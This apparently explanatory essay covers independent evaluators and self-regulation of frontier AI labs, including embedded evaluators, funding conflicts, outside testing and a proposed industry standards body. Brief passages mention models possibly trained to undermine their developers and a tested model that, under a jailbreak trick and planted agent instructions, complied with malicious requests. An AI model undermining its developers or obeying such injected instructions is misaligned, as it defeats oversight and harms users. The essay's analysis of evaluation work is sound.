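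Six people from METR started work at Anthropic in October, and the company can't veto what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). It can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). These terms are better than the old ones. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had to work from Anthropic's internal report alone, and the company could have blocked publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing from the review.

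A second review of the same risk report shows what access can achieve. METR examined Anthropic's claims about AI that speeds up AI research, using a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator who could only test released models would have struggled to reach that conclusion.

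METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where they rested on removed material, but readers still have to take much of it on trust. Bringing every rival into the same body wouldn't solve this, since members compete with each other too. A government supervisor could read the full version in confidence, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no such supervisor.

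OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of all four choices but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to check, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

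METR now works with both companies under separate contracts, so it is already a kind of shared evaluation body, although neither company has joined an organization. They didn't need to agree with each other, which also reduces the antitrust risk. Meta could sign a similar contract without joining a group run by its competitors.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic's arrangement with its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, fits poorly with that standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to probe its newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest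 user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source existed yet.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. More money may help with staffing, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But money doesn't give METR authority that a developer can't revoke. Every voluntary evaluator has this problem, because any developer that lets one in today can become a holdout when the contract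 runs out.

A company can also have legitimate reasons for keeping evaluators out. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. But an evaluation body that works inside several developers holds secrets from all of them, so a break-in there could do more harm than one at any single company.

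Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish whether the claims hold. Apollo warns that this "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Testing a holdout from outside

An evaluation body doesn't need a company's permission to test a model that anyone can download. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published the results of tests it had run on its own computers on three DeepSeek models. One of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. When acting as an agent, the same model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from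 its task. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the best American ones.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese models. But other researchers can download the models and repeat the tests, which they cannot do with METR's findings at Anthropic. Such tests can lead business customers and governments to avoid a careless holdout, and give the holdout some reason to improve.

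Evaluations of a holdout's open-weight models come late. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, more than eight months before CAISI's report, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A holdout that does not release its weights is harder to test, because the evaluator has to use the model as a customer. The developer can then watch the questions, alter the model or close the account.

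A test of released models can also understate a holdout's progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of public models. If, for example, the length of task a holdout's models can complete doubles every four months, and the holdout uses each new model internally for four months before release, its public model will complete tasks only half as long as its best internal model can. If it waits eight months, the public model will complete tasks only a quarter as long.

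An outside body can grade a holdout's products but not its conduct, because outside testing can't show whether the holdout monitors its internal AI agents, which attackers could steal its weights, or what its staff do when a model misbehaves.

### Sharing warnings

A holdout also misses information that the others exchange. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The Forum's *Publications* page lists a February 2026 progress update on sharing threats and vulnerabilities, and a May 2026 brief on reporting and responding to incidents.

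If a member catches a criminal group using its chatbot to write malicious code and tells the other members which accounts and methods the group used, they can block the group too. A non-member like xAI gets no warning, and the group may move to its chatbot. If the warning also leads a software company to fix a flaw, the non-member's users become safer without any effort by the non-member. The Forum also publishes its general advice, such as a 2025 report on third-party assessments, so any developer can use it. This free riding is harmless, since the Forum presumably wants the holdouts to follow its advice.

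Free riding by members is more worrying than a large developer staying out. Members will probably share plenty about criminals and much less about dangerous new skills in their own models. The Forum could cut off a member that never sends warnings, but it can't tell whether a quiet member is hiding something or has found nothing, whereas an embedded evaluator could.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

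The most ambitious plan for a shared body assumed government backing from the start. In April 2026 the lawyer Mark Thomas proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. According to Thomas (2026), Google adopted the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis called for such a body to be operating under federal supervision by the end of the year. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading laboratories would pay for it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community (Fortune, 2026). Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised his proposal (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

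Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed AI standards body, Gold wrote in September (*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks before Amodei's September essay (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and by the end of the month they reportedly planned to go ahead without the government.

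The fullest list of the Authority's planned functions is in 金融界's Chinese summary of the press reports, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the laboratories' earlier promises into specific standards and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, as CAISI does now. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about running it. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. As of early December, they had announced neither a launch nor any rules.

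| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | By law, brokers that deal with the public | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and any others that agree |
| Government overseer | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | None |
| Access to records | Members must hand over what it demands | Presumably what each company agrees to give |
| Punishment | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not yet settled |
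| Cost of leaving | The firm must stop dealing with the public | Some loss of reputation |

Thomas lists the key features of the FINRA model as mandatory membership, industry funding and a government agency that can direct or veto the organisation's actions (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Of these, the Authority would have only industry funding.

### What optional membership costs

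FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had holdouts for decades. Congress authorised the association in 1938 without requiring any broker to join, but let its rules stop members from giving non-members the discounts that dealers gave one another. This was a strong form of Olson's members-only benefit, because a broker who paid the public's price had trouble making money. Some firms still stayed out. In 1964 Congress told the SEC to regulate those firms directly, and in 1983 it ended the two-track system and made membership compulsory.

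The AI companies can't copy the brokers' 1938 arrangement on their own, because an act of Congress authorized it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly refused to deal with developers outside their Authority, they would risk an antitrust suit.

Optional membership weakens the threat of expulsion most of all. According to the Cato Institute, FINRA and its predecessors have relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel members, while the SEC kept authority over important decisions. A broker expelled by FINRA loses its business with the public, but an AI developer expelled by the Authority could keep selling the same models. Insurers, cloud companies or government buyers could change that by requiring the Authority's approval, much as insurers strengthen the nuclear operators' institute.

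Compulsion also creates legal problems. The Washington Legal Foundation raises a constitutional objection to a FINRA for AI. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision. The Authority would avoid this problem because it would have no government power, but it also couldn't force anyone to comply.

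Optional membership can also shift costs onto the developers that join. Suppose a body's testing costs $100 million a year, and the developers split the cost in proportion to revenue. If a developer with 40 percent of the industry's revenue stays out and the body still tests its public models, the others pay $100 million instead of $60 million, an increase of two-thirds. They would then have some reason to stop testing a rival that contributes nothing. Government money would avoid this, which is another reason to take Anthropic's remark about funding seriously.

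### Choosing a lenient evaluator

"Evaluator shopping" means hiring whichever auditor is most likely to approve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three evaluators would catch a given dangerous fault 90, 70 and 40 percent of the time. A developer with something to hide will choose the third. Assigning evaluators at random would raise the average chance of catching the fault to 67 percent, and also using a rating system to bar the worst evaluator would raise it to 80 percent. If developers kept choosing their own evaluators, the two stricter ones would also lose customers and might relax their standards to win them back.

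Anthropic's June proposal for a federal law tries to address the problem of holdouts. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect, and a system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers. On a strict reading of the financial-ties rule, Accenture would have trouble qualifying as Anthropic's evaluator. The law would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That should include Meta and xAI, whether or not they support the Authority.

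Good evidence from another industry supports assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. Measuring smoke is also easier than looking for deception in an AI model.

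But the state required the audits, so the factories couldn't opt out. In a voluntary body, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can avoid it by leaving. The body must therefore either let members pick their evaluators and get weak evaluations, or assign strict evaluators and risk losing the members that most need them.

### Is self-regulation worth having anyway?

The argument for self-regulation is mainly about speed and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops at a different pace from conventional federal rulemaking. An earlier article in the same newspaper called bodies like FINRA opaque and unaccountable, "an administrative state inside the administrative state". Thomas notes in Lawfare that much of the needed organisation already exists, because every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the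 Frontier Model Forum.

The critics include Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg. Gyges suspects that embedding METR at Anthropic could even weaken oversight by creating the appearance of it. The founders might also write standards that favor themselves. Small developers might not be able to afford the tests, and the body could shut out a rival, as the platforms' counter-terrorism forum did with TikTok for years.

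The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomas and Hassabis were defending a body under federal supervision, and so were Google and its partners until the executive order stalled. The case for a body without government backing is more modest. Even without Meta or xAI, it could agree on common tests, define what counts as a serious incident and decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory. Deciding who is qualified would be useful soon, because the six companies that signed the September accord must hire auditors by the end of the year. A holdout does little harm to this work, which is mostly a matter of compatibility. Meta could hire an auditor who meets the Authority's standard without joining the Authority, much as Microsoft's browser came to follow a standard that Microsoft had not helped to start.
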